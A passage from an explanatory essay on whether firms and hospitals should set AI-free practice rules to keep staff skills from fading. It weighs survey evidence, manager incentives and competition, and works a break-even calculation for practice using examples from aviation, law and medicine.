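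BCG sells advice on this subject, so it benefits when executives take the threat seriously. The sample is also so small that, even if BCG had picked the executives at random, the margin of error on "half" would be about 12 percentage points. And the executives gave their impressions, which may be wrong in either direction. Managers at the accounting firm described earlier, for example, didn't notice their staff's skills fading.

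Other surveys have similar weaknesses. The consultancy Horváth surveyed executives at 200 companies, and 74 percent agreed that AI tools make employees unlearn independent thinking and trust answers without checking them, according to osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?*. The question combines two complaints, so it's unclear which of them people were agreeing with. Moody (2026), in *Is AI killing worker cognition?*, collects surveys in which employees also say AI has weakened their judgment or critical thinking. One, from the training-software company TalentLMS, found that workers were using AI to cover gaps in their skills and producing material they couldn't explain.

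No one in these surveys was asked to accept a binding limit. Some employers require AI use, making staff use a set number of tokens (the units of text that AI systems process) or log time on AI platforms, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

### Why institutions break their own rules

An AI-free Friday disrupts little work in a quiet week, but a lot on the day before a product launch. One executive told BCG, "Winning at speed eliminates good debate." If managers cancel the AI-free day whenever work is urgent, staff never practice working without AI under the conditions in which they may need that skill most.

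Managers may also drop a rule because they are rewarded for short-term results. Suppose a team loses output worth 4 this quarter by having an AI-free day but preserves skill worth 10 in later years, so the firm gains 6. If the manager takes the full blame for the lost output but has only a one-in-three chance of still being there to get credit for the skill, the rule is worth 3.3 − 4 = −0.7 to the manager, and even one with perfect self-control would cancel it. Firms could reduce this problem by judging managers partly on how well their staff perform without AI, but they would need to introduce such criteria carefully. When the software company Salesforce introduced new evaluation criteria alongside new technology, its leaders found that the change made employees anxious and distorted their performance.

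Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon have restricted AI use because of its cost, and one firm's bill reached $15 million a month (Bellamy, 2026, *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers*). The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) also attributes changing incentives to cost. These limits are meant to save money, so they aren't commitment devices, and the reason for them disappears if prices fall. Like daily time limits, they may discourage long, instructive conversations more than short requests for finished code.

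Competition makes a voluntary rule harder to keep. A workplace expert quoted in Dunham (2026), *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, argues that companies deciding whether to deploy AI face a prisoner's dilemma, as the two students do in the payoff table. A law firm that bars juniors from using AI may have to charge more than its rivals or accept lower profits. The FAA avoided this problem with simulator training by requiring it of all US airlines at once.

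Staff can also break a rule without their employer knowing. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, 78 percent of executives wanted to discipline employees for using unapproved AI, but only 21 percent of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, according to Fortune (2026). The survey also found that 34 percent didn't know which tools their employer had approved. Before disciplining anyone, an employer would have to make sure staff know the rule exists.

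### When practice without AI pays

Even a rule that everyone follows may cost more than it is worth. Let u be the share of cases in which people must act alone, for example because the AI is down, and s the share that an institution sets aside for practice without it. Practice pays if

u × skill kept > s × AI's advantage

"Skill kept" is how many percentage points better people perform without AI because they have practiced. "AI's advantage" is how many percentage points better people with access to AI perform when they use it than when they don't.

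Suppose a rule sets aside 10 percent of cases for practice without AI, the practice preserves 6 percentage points of accuracy, and using AI adds 5 points. In 1,000 cases, people would practice on 100 and get 5 fewer right than they would have with AI. To make up for those 5, they would have to act alone in more than about 83 other cases, because 83 × 0.06 is about 5. So the rule improves overall accuracy only if u, the share of all cases in which people must act alone, not counting practice, exceeds roughly 8 percent. The assumed 6 points match the drop found in the Polish colonoscopy study, though AI may not have caused that drop.

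The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | u must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.3% |
| One AI-free day in a five-day week (s = 20%) | 16.7% |
| One AI-free week a quarter (s = 7.7%) | 6.4% |
| AI's advantage rises from 5 to 15 points | 25% |
| Practice preserves 20 points of skill instead of 6 | 2.5% |
| A mistake made when acting alone does ten times as much harm | 0.8% |

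The table uses the same amount of preserved skill for rare and frequent practice, which probably overstates the benefit of rare practice. But the first few hours of practice may well preserve more skill than later ones. Suppose one day a week preserves 6 points and one day a month preserves 3, and people must act alone in 20 percent of cases. Weekly practice then yields a net gain of 0.2 correct results per 100 cases and monthly practice yields about 0.36, so the firm does better with monthly practice even though its staff keep less skill.

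AI-free days may be unnecessary for people who often have to act alone, since they already get practice that way. People who rarely act alone do need the days, but they would use the practice so seldom that it is worthwhile only if mistakes would do great harm. The case for scheduled practice is therefore strongest for rare, high-stakes emergencies, such as an autopilot failure.

An institution can also reduce the drawbacks of practicing without automation by choosing the conditions. Airlines can have pilots fly by hand in clear weather and light traffic, or in a simulator, which puts no passengers at risk. Similarly, a programmer may be able to practice on an old error that a colleague has already fixed, as long as it isn't too familiar.

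### Which skills are worth keeping

By this reasoning, some skills are no longer worth maintaining. *Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) gives the example of phone numbers, which people stopped memorizing once their phones stored them. Contact lists rarely fail, and the consequences are minor when they do. Schooling contrasts this with losing the ability to fly an aircraft by hand. *Skill decay* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, would likewise let AI take over paperwork and redundant procedures but keep people making difficult decisions.

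Which skills are worth preserving through such rules changes as AI improves. If an assistant finds almost every programming error and another company's assistant can replace it during an outage, few programmers will need to debug by hand. A firm that still keeps all its programmers in practice may be paying to preserve the skill out of attachment to it.

People who defend such skills reply that someone must still oversee the AI. Firms often give routine cases to AI and exceptions to people, and Jarrahi points out that this leaves the hardest cases to employees who never solved the easier ones. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) raises the same concern about lawyers who supervise AI without having developed the judgment to notice its mistakes. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that firms have always used junior work for both billing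 and training, so automating it removes the work juniors learn from.

Oversight can change the result of the break-even calculation. With the illustrative figures, practice isn't worthwhile if people must act alone in 2 percent of cases. But suppose the AI is also wrong in another 10 percent, and practiced staff correct 6 more of every 100 such errors than unpracticed staff do. The skill is then useful in 12 percent of cases, above the break-even threshold. As with the doctor reading 100 scans, practice helps with oversight only if staff make different mistakes from the AI and don't overrule too many of its correct answers.

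Outages are a simpler argument for maintaining manual skills. EASA notes that pilots normally have to fly by hand when automation fails or when an aircraft departs with its automatic flight system out of order. In 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the airspeed drop. RASG-PA lists poor manual proficiency among the contributing factors, but warns that one extreme accident may not reflect a general pattern. It also credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents overall, so the crash doesn't show that pilots should fly without automation.

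How much people should practice for an outage depends partly on how quickly lost skills return. Jarrahi thinks that in many cases people can't redevelop a lost skill, but RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis in which Puentes reported that flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice. Five minutes is still too long for a pilot whose autopilot disconnects close to the ground, and the finding may not apply to judgment or diagnosis. If it does, a programmer whose assistant goes down for an afternoon could relearn a good deal on the spot and wouldn't need a weekly AI-free day.

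### Who bears the cost

The break-even calculation adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. In the example, 5 of every 1,000 patients or clients get a wrong result that AI would have prevented. They gain nothing from the practice unless they need help during a later outage. The doctor or lawyer gains a skill, the institution gains some protection, and future patients or clients get most of the benefit.

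Teaching hospitals have long faced a similar problem, because trainees must treat patients before they are experts. With AI, though, even an experienced doctor might deliberately leave a better tool switched off. Patients might reasonably want to know this beforehand. But if a hospital asks for consent, many may refuse, and those who agree could be the ones who least understand the choice.

Professionals can practice many tasks without AI and still give people the benefit of it. A radiologist, for example, can make a diagnosis, then check the AI's before acting on it, so the patient only waits slightly longer. This doesn't fully reproduce an outage, because the radiologist knows that help is coming. It also doesn't work for colonoscopies, where a growth that the doctor misses may be out of view by the time the AI is consulted. Hospitals could have doctors practice those on simulators or recorded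 examinations, and pay for the time themselves.

A rule limiting lawyers' use of AI can cost their clients money. If a junior lawyer spends six hours on a document that AI could draft in minutes, the firm can bill the client for that time or absorb it as a training expense. Clients have less reason to pay for training now that they can see how little AI drafting costs. A firm that absorbs the expense has more reason to abandon the rule when profits fall.
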